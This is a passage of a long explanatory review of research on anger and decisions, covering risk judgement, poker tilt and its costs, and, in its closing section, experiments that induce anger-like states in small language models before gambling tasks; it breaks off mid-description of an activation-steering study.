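In Lerner and Keltner's first test, 97 undergraduates at the University of California filled in questionnaires about how prone they were to fear and anger. They then estimated how many Americans die a year from each of 12 causes, such as strokes, brain cancer and floods, knowing that car accidents kill 50,000.

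More fearful students gave higher estimates of deaths and angrier students gave lower ones, after Lerner and Keltner controlled for the tendency of students prone to one emotion to be prone to the other. The test statistics they report imply partial correlations of about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger. These are small effects, and the one for anger only just reached statistical significance. Lerner and Keltner compared the students' estimates with one another, not with the true numbers of deaths, so the result shows that angrier people judge risks to be lower but not whether they judge them less accurately.

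Lerner and Keltner reported four experiments in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In the first, 75 students faced a well-known problem that asks them to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Fearful students tended to prefer the certain programme and angry students the gamble, whether the problem described the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

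In the second experiment, 601 students estimated their own chances of various good and bad events. Angry people were optimistic, and their answers were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. In the third, with 118 participants, angry and fearful people differed much less when it was clear how certain and controllable an event was. This fits the theory, since emotions have less influence on how people judge clear cases. In the fourth, the experimenters made people angry or afraid instead of measuring their temperaments, and again found opposite patterns in the two groups.

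Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) published the first direct replication of these experiments, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, which repeated the first three with 780 American adults online. They had noticed that some of the original results were marginal, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, and that the third experiment lost information by sorting people into angry, fearful and happy groups. They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

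The results for anger depend heavily on how they are analysed. Participants rated their anger on a four-point scale, their chances compared with other people's on a nine-point scale, and their preference for the risky programme on a six-point scale. The last column below gives the change Lu and colleagues found for each extra point of anger among people who were equally fearful and equally happy.

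| | Correlation with anger | Change per point of anger, other emotions equal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | −0.15 | +0.22 |
| Optimism about good events | 0.06 | +0.68 |
| Optimism about avoiding bad events | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Preference for the risky programme | 0.10 | +0.42 |

Angry people were slightly more pessimistic overall than calm people. They were more optimistic only when compared with calm people who were equally fearful and unhappy. That comparison is the right one for testing a theory about anger itself, but it can mislead anyone trying to predict what a bad-tempered colleague will do, because bad-tempered people are usually also more fearful and less happy.

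The separate results for good and bad events are harder to reconcile with the theory. Other emotions being equal, angry people thought they were more likely than others to experience good events, and also bad ones. Someone who feels certain and in control should expect to avoid a bad event such as a car accident. Since risk usually means the chance of something bad, the result for bad events seems to count against the claim that angry people see less risk. However, estimating one's own chance of misfortune is a different task from estimating how many Americans die in floods.

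Anger was associated with a preference for gambling, as Lerner and Keltner had found, but the simple correlation of 0.10 is below 0.12, the smallest effect of interest Lu and colleagues had set in advance. Fear had no detectable relation to the choice between programmes. Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, accepted the study after peer review, and one reviewer called the replication partially successful, which seems fair. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth experiment, so the claim that anger causes people to take risks has not yet been tested in a similar way.

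Two other findings suggest that certainty and control are not the whole explanation. Psychologists class hope with fear as an emotion of low certainty and low control, which would predict pessimism about ambiguous events, but Lu and colleagues found that hopeful people were optimistic. Sadness also involves low certainty and control, yet Raghunathan and Pham (1999), in *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, found that sad people preferred high-risk, high-reward gambles and jobs, while anxious people preferred safe ones. In their explanation, sad people look for a reward to replace what they have lost, while anxious people try to reduce uncertainty. Angry people may likewise take risks partly because they want to win.

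### Judgements that anger may improve

*How anger can make us more rational* (Jarrett, 2011) describes two experiments by Maia Young and colleagues which found that anger reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports what one already believes. One might expect the opposite if anger makes people feel certain.

The first experiment involved 97 undergraduates who believed that hands-free kits made it safer to use a phone while driving. Some wrote about a time they had been exceptionally angry, some about a time they had been sad, and some about ordinary events. Each then saw one-sentence summaries of eight articles for and against hands-free kits and chose five to read in full. The angry students chose more articles that contradicted their opinion, and they moved further from that opinion after reading. A second experiment, with 89 adults before the 2008 American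 presidential election, found the same preference for opposing articles among supporters of both Barack Obama and John McCain.

The angry participants seem to have read the other side because they were looking for something to fight, not because they had become fair-minded. The effect in the second experiment depended entirely on a "moving against" tendency, which Young's team measured with statements such as "I wanted to assault something or someone". The angry participants still ended up better informed, and Young's team suggested that an angry person might make a good devil's advocate in a meeting. But the anger in these experiments came from a memory unrelated to phones or elections. Someone who is furious with the people on the other side of a debate may read their articles only to find mistakes, and choosing what to read is only one part of forming a sound opinion.

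Khan, DePaoli and Maimaran, in *The Unique Role of Anger among Negative Emotions in Goal-Directed Decision Making* (2018), report another advantage of anger, which they do attribute to certainty and control. Shoppers comparing features often forget what they wanted. Khan and colleagues reasoned that people who feel sure of themselves would spend less time on such trade-offs and choose according to their goals.

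In the first of six studies, 271 people took part in what they thought were unrelated tasks. Some read and wrote about how fast a car was, others about how roomy it was, and a third group did a neutral word puzzle. Half then looked at angry faces and described something that had made them very angry, while the other half did neutral versions of these tasks. Finally, everyone chose between a laptop with a faster processor and one with a larger hard drive.

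Among people who had been thinking about speed, 88 percent of the angry participants chose the faster laptop, compared with 69 percent of the others. Among people who had been thinking about capacity, 51 percent of the angry participants chose the larger drive, compared with 36 percent of the others. With only about 45 people in each group, these gaps are uncertain. The standard errors that Khan and colleagues report for each group imply a standard error of about 8 percentage points for the 19-point gap and about 11 for the 15-point gap.

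In the other studies, angry people made more goal-consistent choices than frightened or sad people did. They were also less likely to put off choosing or to pick an option merely because it was in the middle, and they were more satisfied with their choices afterwards.

It is less clear whether the first study shows better decisions, because the participants had not arrived wanting a fast laptop. The experimenters had put the idea of speed into their heads a few minutes earlier by having them write about a car. Choosing the faster laptop might show that angry people stick to their goals, or that they are easier to influence. The studies of middle options and postponed choices avoid this problem because they did not give people a goal. Even so, ignoring trade-offs helps only someone who already knows what matters most to him. A shopkeeper who wants a low price above all may be right not to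 agonise over the colour of the packaging, but he would be unwise to give as little thought to the clause about late deliveries.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made a much broader claim, that people cannot choose well without emotion. Zizzo (2003), in *Anger, Rationality and Neuroeconomics*, describes Damasio's patient Elliot, who had damage to the prefrontal cortex and felt very little emotion. Elliot could analyse his options and their likely consequences but was unsure how to decide between them. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour weighing up two dates for his next appointment, then calmly agreed when someone chose for him.

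Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When something turns out badly, the body reacts, for instance by sweating. When a person later considers a similar option, part of this reaction returns and marks the option as one to avoid, perhaps before they can say why.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues developed the Iowa Gambling Task to study such decisions. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty. The player does not know how the decks differ:

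| | Won on each card | Won on ten cards | Lost on ten cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decks A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Decks C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

The high-paying decks therefore lose $25 per card on average, while the low-paying ones gain $25. Healthy players usually shift to the low-paying decks. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex tend to keep drawing from the high-paying ones.

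In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured how much players sweated during the game. Healthy players began to sweat when they were about to draw from a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. The experiment seemed to show that the body could guide people to good choices before conscious knowledge did. Pfister and Böhm cite this line of research in arguing that decisions made without emotion might be far from optimal.

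Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the evidence in 2004. Bechara's team had asked players fairly general questions about what they thought was going on. Maia and McClelland asked more detailed questions at regular intervals and found that players who were choosing well could nearly always say enough about the decks to explain their choices. If players already know which decks are better, that knowledge can explain their success without a bodily signal.

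This removes the most striking evidence for the hypothesis but doesn't refute it. A player may know that a deck is bad and still need some feeling about it to stop drawing from it. Elliot had a similar problem, since he understood his options but could not choose. The philosopher Jon Elster replied to Damasio that people can also settle such cases with rules of thumb, though he accepted that in practice they may often rely on gut feelings.

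The task provides little evidence about anger, because unease about a deck after losing money on it is closer to fear. Elliot showed anger only rarely and briefly, but according to Zizzo, Damasio believed that patients with damage in the middle of the prefrontal cortex could still feel it. If so, an inability to feel anger does not explain their bad choices.

### The price of self-control

People sometimes start a fight knowing they will regret it. *The Heat of the Moment* (Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2007) models being "of two minds" in this way as the interaction of two systems. The deliberative system considers a person's broad and long-term goals. The affective system, which covers emotions and drives such as hunger, responds mainly to what will happen soon. It acts first, and the person then has to use willpower to do anything else.

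In simplified form, the person chooses the option with the highest value of

U(option) − h × [M(favourite) − M(option)]

U is how good the option is by the person's considered goals, and M is how strongly emotion pushes him towards it. The favourite is the option he would choose on emotion alone, so the term in brackets is zero if he chooses it and grows as he moves away from it. The number h is how much effort self-control takes per unit of resistance.

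Consider the shopkeeper again, with a supplier who has just cheated him. Fighting would lose him $200, so U is −200 for fighting and 0 for letting it go. Suppose that his anger pushes him towards a fight with a strength of 100 and that nothing pushes him the other way:

Fight: −200 − h × 0 = −200

Let it go: 0 − h × 100 = −100h

He lets it go if h is less than 2 and fights if it is more. He may start a fight because he is angrier than usual or because restraint is harder for him than usual, perhaps when he is tired or under stress. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue also suggest that willpower runs down with use, so people who have to budget tightly may have less of it left for other decisions. Psychologists have since had trouble replicating that effect, so this part of the model has weaker support.

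The cost of self-control resembles Frank's emotional tax, except that the shopkeeper feels it at the moment he restrains himself. Whether he is irrational to fight depends on how we count that cost. If holding back is as unpleasant for him as losing $250, he may be right to fight. But if we judge him only by U, he has made a $200 mistake.

Zizzo is stricter, holding that economists can call an angry choice rational only if the chooser is maximising a stable and reasonably simple utility function. Someone who wants to hurt people who have wronged them can meet this condition. He illustrates a difficulty with Jane, who normally thinks punching another driver is a bad idea, given the legal penalties, but thinks it is a good one during a road rage. Each view is right by her preferences at the time. The theory of rational choice takes preferences as given, so it cannot be used to decide which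 set of preferences she ought to have.

Jane could bind herself while she is calm, by letting someone else drive, for instance, but she may not see the need. In *Hot-Cold Empathy Gaps and Medical Decision Making* (2005), Loewenstein reviews evidence that calm people underestimate how much strong feelings will change what they want. People who are feeling a strong emotion make the opposite mistake and expect to keep wanting what they want now. So Jane will probably take too few precautions while calm, and once she is angry she will probably overestimate how glad she will be tomorrow that she threw the punch.

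### Anger about the decision and anger from elsewhere

A person can learn something useful from anger that the decision itself causes. If an offer makes the shopkeeper angry, it is probably lower than he expected, and he has learned how much he minds. But his anger is a better guide to his expectations than to the size of his loss. Zizzo describes an experiment by Ronald Bosman and colleagues in which one player set a tax on another player's money. The second player could destroy some of the money before the tax was due. Players destroyed more when the experimenters had given them the money than when they had earned it, apparently because they had expected a lower tax on money they had not worked for.

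The same anger is no guide to other parts of the decision. The supplier's disgraceful behaviour gives the shopkeeper a reason to want to see him in court, but it doesn't raise the shopkeeper's chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent. If anger makes people feel more certain in general, one would expect it to do harm here, because the shopkeeper's anger is justified and he has no obvious reason to distrust the certainty that comes with it.

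Anger caused by something unrelated to a decision carries no information about that decision. In *Rage and reason* (1999), Julie Goldberg, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock showed people a video of an adult beating a teenager, then asked them to judge four unrelated cases of wrongdoing. Viewers who had heard that the attacker escaped punishment judged the other cases more harshly, but those who had heard that he was punished did not. Lerner and Keltner suggest that anger stops affecting unrelated judgements once justice is done, even if the feeling persists.

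One might defend the harsher viewers on the grounds that strictness makes sense in a world where attackers go free. Lerner and Keltner reject this defence because the participants firmly believed that the video had not affected their later judgements. This isn't very strong evidence, since people can be unaware of good reasons as well as bad ones. But it does suggest that people may not detect the influence of earlier anger just by asking themselves whether they are still angry about something else.

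Having to answer for a judgement seems to work better. In an earlier experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, anger from an unrelated source made people more punitive, but less so if they expected to have to justify their decisions. Raghunathan and Pham found that sadness and anxiety had less effect when people chose for someone else, and the same may be true of anger. Waiting should also help. In a 1991 study by Nico Frijda and colleagues, half of the emotional episodes people described lasted an hour or less, and 78 percent lasted no more than a day.

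Anger from an unrelated source does not always make decisions worse. Young's students and Khan's shoppers were angry about old memories that had nothing to do with phones or laptops, yet they apparently read more widely and hesitated less. Their anger changed how they went about the task, in a way that happened to correct a common fault. A shopkeeper who can never decide between two suppliers might therefore choose better after a quarrel at home, while one who already decides too quickly would probably choose worse.

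## What is tilt in poker, and what does it cost?

We can estimate what tilt costs because online poker sites record every bet, and a player can often work out which choice would earn the most on average. It is harder to tell how much anger costs a shopkeeper, because few of his decisions have a clearly right answer and nobody keeps a record of them.

The word "tilt" comes from pinball. According to *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?* (Cregan, Toth and Campbell, 2024), frustrated players would shake the machine, which then displayed "tilt" and ended the game.

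Moreau et al. (2022) define tilt as a sudden and uncontrolled change in how someone gambles, brought on by frustration. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, describes it in HuffPost as being too upset to think rationally. The first definition is mainly about behaviour and the second about a state of mind, and one can occur without the other. A furious player may still fold every hand he ought to fold, in which case his anger costs him no money at the table.

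### From a bad beat to a bad call

In Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five more in stages for everyone to use. At each stage, a player can fold and give up the hand, call by matching an opponent's bet, or raise. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot. Otherwise, the best hand wins. A player with poor cards can therefore win by bluffing.

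Players often tilt after a "bad beat", losing a hand they were very likely to win. Long losing runs and tiredness can also cause tilt, as can "needling", when an opponent tries to annoy the player.

The Finnish researchers Palomäki, Laakasuo and Salmela analysed 54 stories by online players about heavy losses to study how an episode of tilt develops. Typically the player first felt numb or disbelieving, then felt that the loss was unfair. One man convinced himself that his losses were a great injustice that fate would eventually put right. The players kept gambling to win the money back, and afterwards many were sad, disappointed in themselves or unable to sleep. One player had lost two months' winnings in a day.

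The sense of injustice seems to come from a natural mistake about probability. A pair of aces is the best starting hand, and if two players bet everything before the shared cards appear, the aces win about 80 percent of the time. Someone who bets $100 on them against an opponent's $100 therefore gains $60 on average. But in any single hand he either wins or loses $100. Palomäki and his colleagues suggest that he feels entitled to win simply because he was the favourite, so a loss feels unfair even though he should expect it about one time in five.

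This means that a player who chases losses is trying to set things right as well as win back money. Loss chasing resembles ordinary anger, except that often nobody has wronged the player. Some players blame someone anyway. One of the less experienced writers was particularly annoyed at losing to opponents who didn't realize how badly they were playing, although a good player should hope to meet such opponents.

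He then tends to play looser, staying in hands with weaker cards, and more aggressively, betting and raising more. Neither is always a mistake, but a player who does either because of the last hand is no longer responding to the cards in the current one.

### What a tilted call costs

A made-up example shows how the losses add up. Suppose that a player must call $50 for a chance to win the $100 already in the pot, and that there will be no more betting. If p is his chance of having the better hand, calling is worth

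p × $100 − (1 − p) × $50

on average. This is zero when p is one-third, so he should call if his chance is better than that and fold if it is worse. Players call this comparison pot odds. Now suppose that he is frustrated and calls with a 20 percent chance:

0.2 × $100 − 0.8 × $50 = −$20

If he makes fifteen such calls in an evening, he loses $300 on average.

Like the shopkeeper who sues, the player may have misjudged his chances or may want something besides money. Moreau et al. give "my turn will come" as a typical belief of someone on tilt. If he knows the odds and calls because he badly wants to beat this opponent, the satisfaction would have to be worth another $100 each time he won to justify the call.

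He can't reliably tell from that evening's results what he did wrong. A player who makes fifteen bad calls, each with a 20 percent chance of winning, still breaks even or better about 16 percent of the time. A player who makes fifteen good calls, each with a 40 percent chance, gains $150 on average but loses money about 22 percent of the time. One night's result is therefore only weak evidence of whether a player was on tilt.

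Bad luck and tilt are especially easy to confuse because bad luck often leads to tilt. Suppose the player loses $500 when his aces are beaten, and then another $300 through bad calls. He will remember losing $800, but tilt cost him only $300, because he was right to bet on the aces.

### What players report

Most research on tilt relies on questionnaires. On the 17-item Online Poker Tilt Scale, players report how often they have experiences such as feeling frustrated, losing control, taking more risks or hitting the keyboard harder. Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 4 for "almost every time".

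Moreau, Chauchard and colleagues (2020), in *Tilt in Online Poker*, gave this scale to 291 online players in France and Quebec, along with questionnaires about gambling problems, mistaken beliefs about gambling, anxiety, depression and impulsivity. Twenty-eight, or just under 10 percent, were probable problem gamblers. In the final model, only frequent tilt (standardised coefficient 0.49) and mistaken beliefs about gambling (0.20) predicted gambling problems. Together they accounted for 45 percent of the variation in problem-gambling scores. Anxiety and depression were correlated with tilt but did not separately predict gambling problems.

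Some of this strong association probably comes from overlap in the questions, because losing control is part of both what the tilt scale measures and what it means to have a gambling problem. The players answered all the questions at one time, so we can't tell from the data whether tilt leads to problem gambling or problem gamblers tilt more. Moreau and colleagues also revised their model after the first version fitted poorly, so the final version's good fit is less impressive.

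In the Finnish stories, experienced players tended to dismiss bad luck as "variance", the ordinary ups and downs of a game of chance, and to get angry at their own mistakes instead. But when Palomäki, Laakasuo and Salmela surveyed 417 online players, the more experienced ones reported more severe tilt, once the researchers accounted for whether players thought experience had helped them. How much a player minded losing was the strongest predictor of severe tilt.

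Experienced players may report more tilt because they play more and have more chances to get upset. Players who believed experience had cured them of tilt reported tilting less, but this is hardly independent evidence, since both answers reflect the same opinion of themselves. Moreau and colleagues associate experience with less severe tilt, while Cregan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, which seems more accurate.

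### How players bet after losing

Hand histories, the sites' records of play, show what players did without relying on what they remember or are willing to admit in a questionnaire. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman used such records in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* (2009) and found that experienced players typically changed their style after winning or losing a big pot. Most notably, they played less cautiously after a big loss, apparently hoping that lucky cards would win the money back.

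The Irrelevant Investor, a finance blog, quotes a book by Allison Schrager on what is probably the same study, a review of more than 500,000 online hands. About two-thirds of players played more loosely after a loss than after a win. By chance alone, about half would have done so, so the tendency is real but far from universal.

None of this proves that the players were angry. Smith and his colleagues explain the behavior by the break-even hypothesis of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which holds that people who are behind will take bets they would normally refuse if the bets might get them back to even. A calm person could do this. *Staying ahead and getting even* (Eil and Lien, 2014) examined whether experienced online players judge their results against a reference point. Someone who plays often and is good at calculating expected values should hardly change his attitude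 to risk because of a small win or loss. But if he cares about a reference point, he may become bolder as he moves away from it in either direction, and tilt would not explain why he becomes bolder when he is winning.

Recorded play therefore shows the change of strategy but leaves its cause uncertain. It can also show what the change costs. Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, analysed two-player tournaments on the site PokerStars, using 357,352 matches from the most active one percent of players. Each match ended when one player had all the chips, and the players then chose whether to start again against someone else.

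Between 10 and 18 percent of these players, depending on the type of tournament, were significantly more likely to stop when ahead than when behind. Lambrecht calls them gain-exit players. They were more skilled than average and won more of their matches, but they played worse when they were behind for the session. Other players did no worse when behind, so tougher opponents at certain times of day probably don't explain the difference.

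Slightly worse decisions can halve a skilled player's profit because his margin after the site's fee is so thin. The odds in Lambrecht's simpler model imply that a typical gain-exit player won about 53.7 percent of matches normally and 52.9 percent when behind. If the site took 4 percent of the prize money, his average profit on each dollar staked would fall from about three cents to about a cent and a half. Lambrecht estimates that expected profit falls by roughly 30 to 50 percent.

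This is probably the best available estimate of what playing on after losses costs, but it is not robust. Lambrecht treated a break of at least an hour as the end of a session, and the result lost statistical significance when he used two hours. He suggests that a break of one to two hours may be enough to clear a player's head. The effect may also be too weak to survive a reasonable change in method. Over the whole period, gain-exit players did not earn significantly less than the others.

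### Playing tired

*Sleep or Play Online Poker?* (Hamel, Bastien and colleagues, 2021) combined both kinds of evidence in a four-week study of 23 regular players. The players kept a daily sleep diary and filled in the tilt scale after days when they had played, and 19 also supplied hand histories. The researchers counted a session as sleep-deprived if it ended at least 16 hours after the player woke up, and 119 of the nearly 600 sessions met that definition.

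In these sessions, the players reported more emotional tilt, meaning anger, frustration and acting out. They also played more hands and had worse financial results. They reported no significant difference in cognitive tilt, which covers poorer concentration, riskier choices and less rational decisions.

The differences were small. Hamel and colleagues analysed the scores on a logarithmic scale. Converted back, emotional tilt averaged about 3.2 out of a possible 48 in sleep-deprived sessions and 2.3 in the others. The difference in winnings was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Most of the 19 players lost money over the four weeks, and a player who usually loses will lose more if he plays more hands, even if he plays no worse than usual.

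It is also possible that frustration and losses caused the lack of sleep, rather than the reverse. A player who is losing at midnight may stay up until three to win the money back, and his session then counts as sleep-deprived. An experiment in which researchers told players when to stop could separate the two explanations, but Hamel and colleagues observed people playing as they normally would.

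More than three-quarters of the players had played for over five years, and Hamel and colleagues think this experience may have protected their decisions even when they were upset. They cite laboratory work by Morgan in which negative emotions led less experienced players to take more risks but did not affect experienced ones. This may be right, but the cognitive tilt scores depended on players noticing when their decisions got worse, and a player in that state may not notice.

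### Sports bettors and video gamers

Torrance, Roderique-Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualising emotional and cognitive dysregulation amongst sports bettors*, compared how often people thought they had tilted with how many symptoms they reported. They gave 225 British sports bettors a shortened tilt scale that did not mention the word, and separately asked how often they had tilted in the past six months. The answers fell into three groups:

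| Group | Number of bettors | Average problem-gambling score |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious tilters | 24 | 9.0 |
| Unconscious tilters | 71 | 4.8 |
| Non-tilters | 130 | 1.0 |

A score of 8 or more indicates a gambling problem. The middle group reported more symptoms than average but only about an average number of tilting episodes. They seem to have underestimated their tilt rather than missed it, so "unconscious" may be too strong a word for them.

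The conscious tilters had the most symptoms and the most serious gambling problems, so knowing that they tilted had apparently not stopped them. They and the unconscious tilters also used instant deposits more. These deposits let a bettor who has run out of money add more to his account during a match.

Tilt seldom costs video game players money, but they describe much the same experience as poker players. Cregan and colleagues surveyed 1,007 gamers and found that anger was by far the best predictor of tilt, with a standardised coefficient of 0.559. Anxiety and dejection made almost no difference once anger was in the model. This suggests that tilt involves anger specifically, rather than unpleasant feelings in general. However, the gamers were describing their emotions during tilt, so the result is better evidence of what they mean by the word than of what causes tilt.

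To study the anger by itself, Michałkiewicz, Strojny and Strojny (2025), in *The anatomy of rage*, developed an 11-item Rage in Gaming scale using a survey of 267 players. Players report how often they notice certain feelings, bodily reactions and changes in their thinking compared with their usual play. Players and researchers often use "rage" and "tilt" interchangeably, but Michałkiewicz and colleagues chose "rage" for the emotional reaction, noting that "tilt" tends to refer to a fall in performance. The distinction is useful because someone can feel rage without playing worse.

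### Could it pay to be known for tilting?

A shopkeeper can benefit from a hot temper because suppliers are afraid to cheat him. A poker player might hope for a similar benefit, since opponents have less reason to bluff him if they know he calls when angry.

To see what this is worth, suppose that there is $50 in the pot and one round of betting left. The angry player has a middling hand. His opponent is equally likely to have a hand that beats it or one that loses to it, and can bet $50 or check, which means not betting. The opponent always bets the winning hands. The table gives the angry player's average winnings from this point on, which depend on how often he calls and how often his opponent bluffs with the losing hands:

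| | Opponent always bluffs | Opponent bluffs half the time | Opponent never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | $25.00 | $12.50 | $0 |
| Calls half the time | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Always folds | $0 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

If his opponent knows that he always calls, the opponent never bluffs. The caller then wins the $50 pot half the time and loses $50 to a better hand the other half, so he averages nothing. A player who called half the time would average $12.50 whatever his opponent did. Poker players use "value betting" to mean betting a strong hand in the hope of a call, and someone who calls in anger is an ideal target for it.

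This follows from a general result about two-player games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses. If an opponent knows a player's strategy and responds to it as well as possible, the player wins no more than his best strategy would have guaranteed him. A known temper therefore cannot improve on the best play. Frank's story about the briefcase is different because Jones and Smith both lose if Jones goes to court, so Smith wants to avoid it, whereas an angry poker player's bad call makes money for his opponent.

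Anger could still help if nobody expected it. In the table, an opponent who believes that the player always folds will always bluff, and a player who then loses his temper and calls will average $25. His temper is valuable only while opponents don't know about it, whereas Frank describes a temper that is valuable when others do know. Someone who usually folds too often might also play better when slightly angry. The two-player result does not carry over to a six-player game, where the others may gain or lose from a fight between two players. Real opponents also do not always respond well, and some might avoid an angry player when they should be betting into him.

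There is little direct evidence on how opponents treat someone with a reputation for tilting, because the hand-history studies look at how players behave after losses. Lambrecht's tournaments give a partial answer. Each match was against a new opponent who might know nothing about the earlier matches, yet gain-exit players still did worse when behind. This suggests that their own decisions were costing them money before anyone could exploit their temper.

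In a 2010 analysis of more than 28 million hands, Kyle Siler found that losing players won most of the small pots but lost large ones by calling too often. This fits the table, although most of these players were presumably bad at poker rather than angry.

Needling is perhaps the most telling sign that tilt hurts a player, since opponents would have little reason to provoke someone whose anger made him harder to beat. In Gneezy and Imas's experiments, men provoked their rivals more often when anger made the rivals easier to beat. If a player is known to tilt, opponents may therefore bluff him less but insult him more.

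### Stopping, waiting and deciding in advance

A common remedy is a stop-loss rule, by which a player decides before he sits down to leave once he has lost a certain amount. The rule is crude, because it cannot distinguish tilt from bad luck. Suppose that a good player earns $20 an hour when calm and loses $60 an hour on tilt. If q is the chance that he is on tilt when he reaches his limit, another hour is worth

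(1 − q) × $20 − q × $60

on average, so he should leave if q is more than one in four. If he is less likely than that to be on tilt, the rule makes him give up profitable hands because of a few unlucky ones.

A plan to leave only when on tilt often fails because, as Duke argues, someone who is not thinking rationally cannot rely on his own judgement of whether he is, just as a drunk person is a poor judge of whether he can drive. Her solution is to "pre-decide", which means choosing while still in a fit state to do so. People who expect to drink hand over their car keys first. In arguments with her teenage children, Duke has decided in advance to walk away and make no decisions until everyone has calmed down, which may take an hour or a day. A stop-loss rule works the same way, since a player can check how much he has lost without judging his own state of mind.

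But a player who reaches his limit can still tell himself that tonight is an exception, and the sports bettors who knew they were on tilt suggest that self-knowledge is not enough. The keys work better because they are a form of binding. A poker player can come closer to binding himself by keeping only a fixed sum in his account and making it slow to add more. Removing instant deposits might help sports bettors in the same way, though Torrance and colleagues' survey cannot show whether people tilt because deposits are easy or look for easy deposits because they are on tilt.

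Records of play offer only limited evidence for stop-loss rules. Lambrecht found that between 1 and 12 percent of players, depending on the type of tournament, were more likely to stop when behind. These players tended to be less skilled, but their earnings did not differ significantly from those of the rest. Stopping when behind did make their results tend towards occasional large wins, whereas those who tended to stop when ahead were more prone to occasional large losses. These findings don't show whether adopting a stop-loss rule remedies tilt, because Lambrecht inferred the players' habits from what they did, and many may never have had a rule. Testing the remedy would require assigning stop-loss limits at random and seeing whether players who kept to them made fewer bad calls.

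Leaving the table for a while has somewhat more support. Hamel and colleagues list it as a strategy that experienced players use, and if Lambrecht is right about breaks, an hour or two may be enough. Cregan and colleagues found that gamers who distracted themselves reported less tilt, though the coefficient was only −0.114. Smith and his colleagues suggest that investors might also need a holiday after a large loss, or someone to watch them closely.

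A player can also try to change how he sees the loss. The experienced Finns who attributed a bad beat to variance saw no injustice to correct, so they had less reason to chase their losses. A player who stays calm this way can keep playing while he has an advantage, but changing how he sees a loss is harder to do on purpose than leaving the table. A beginner can learn in a minute that aces lose one time in five, but may need to lose with them many times before it stops feeling unfair.

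## Do language models show anything like anger or tilt?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a passage of text will continue. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Plenty of that writing comes from angry people and from gamblers chasing their losses. A model could therefore make the choices an angry person would make simply because such choices often follow angry words in its training text.

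The experiments on this question measure what models choose and write, and they do not show that a model feels anything. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) call some models' betting "addiction-like" but say they mean only that it matches the behaviour clinicians look for in gamblers. Similarly, a model's rating of its own mood may help predict what it does next without being a report of a feeling.

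### An angry scene before a card game

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Iowa Gambling Task to test whether anger from an unrelated source affects a model's decisions. In this game, players choose from four decks, and the two with the highest payouts lose money in the long run. The researchers asked models to write a short scene that would make someone angry, without naming the emotion. Before the game began, they put the scene into the conversation as something the model had said about itself.

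To check that the scenes worked, Ho and colleagues had six models write and rate scenes for anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness, 40 times each. The models consistently rated the angry scenes as unpleasant and highly arousing. In two models the ratings for anger overlapped with those for sadness, so the researchers left these two out of the main experiment. The models also rated anxious scenes as unpleasant and arousing, so the ratings separate anger from sadness better than from anxiety.

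The remaining four models were small, ranging from about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to about 20 billion for the largest, GPT-oss-20b. Each model played in three ways: with only a list of past results, with brief written reasoning before each choice, and with notes on what it had learned so far. Each of the twelve combinations of model and way of playing played 18 games in each condition.

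Anger had no significant effect on how well models chose in rounds 21 to 40 in any of the twelve combinations, and induced emotion made no significant difference on average to results over the whole game. Anger did affect how soon some models settled on a deck, which Ho and colleagues define as first picking the same deck three times in a row. When Qwen2.5-7B saw only the list of past results, it settled about 11 rounds earlier after the angry scene (p = 0.0003), which is unlikely to be a fluke even among twelve combinations. But GPT-oss-20b, also shown only past results, settled later after the angry scene, by 0.85 of a standard deviation.

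If anger made models more certain, as Lerner and Keltner proposed it does people, we would expect every model to settle on a deck earlier. Picking the same deck three times in a row is also weak evidence of having settled on it, because someone choosing at random would start such a run around round 19 on average.

Ho and colleagues also conclude that anger makes some models less sensitive to penalties. They looked at games in which a note-taking model had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds. In the next 20 rounds, GPT-oss-20b recovered less after an angry scene than without one. A second model showed the same pattern more weakly, but only GPT-oss-20b's result was statistically significant.

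In the comparison games the models apparently played with no scene at all, so a difference could come from having any vivid story in the conversation rather than from anger in particular. A calm story of the same length would have been a better control. Ho and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment on people, which found that happy players improved quickly and sad ones more gradually, but it provides no human benchmark for anger.

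### Adding anger to a model's internal state

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, intervened more directly. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. Lin and colleagues recorded these numbers while models read about events that had made people angry, and compared them with the numbers for events that had caused other emotions. From the difference they calculated a direction, s, that goes with anger. While a model was making a decision, they added this direction to the middle third of its layers:

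new state = old state + α × s

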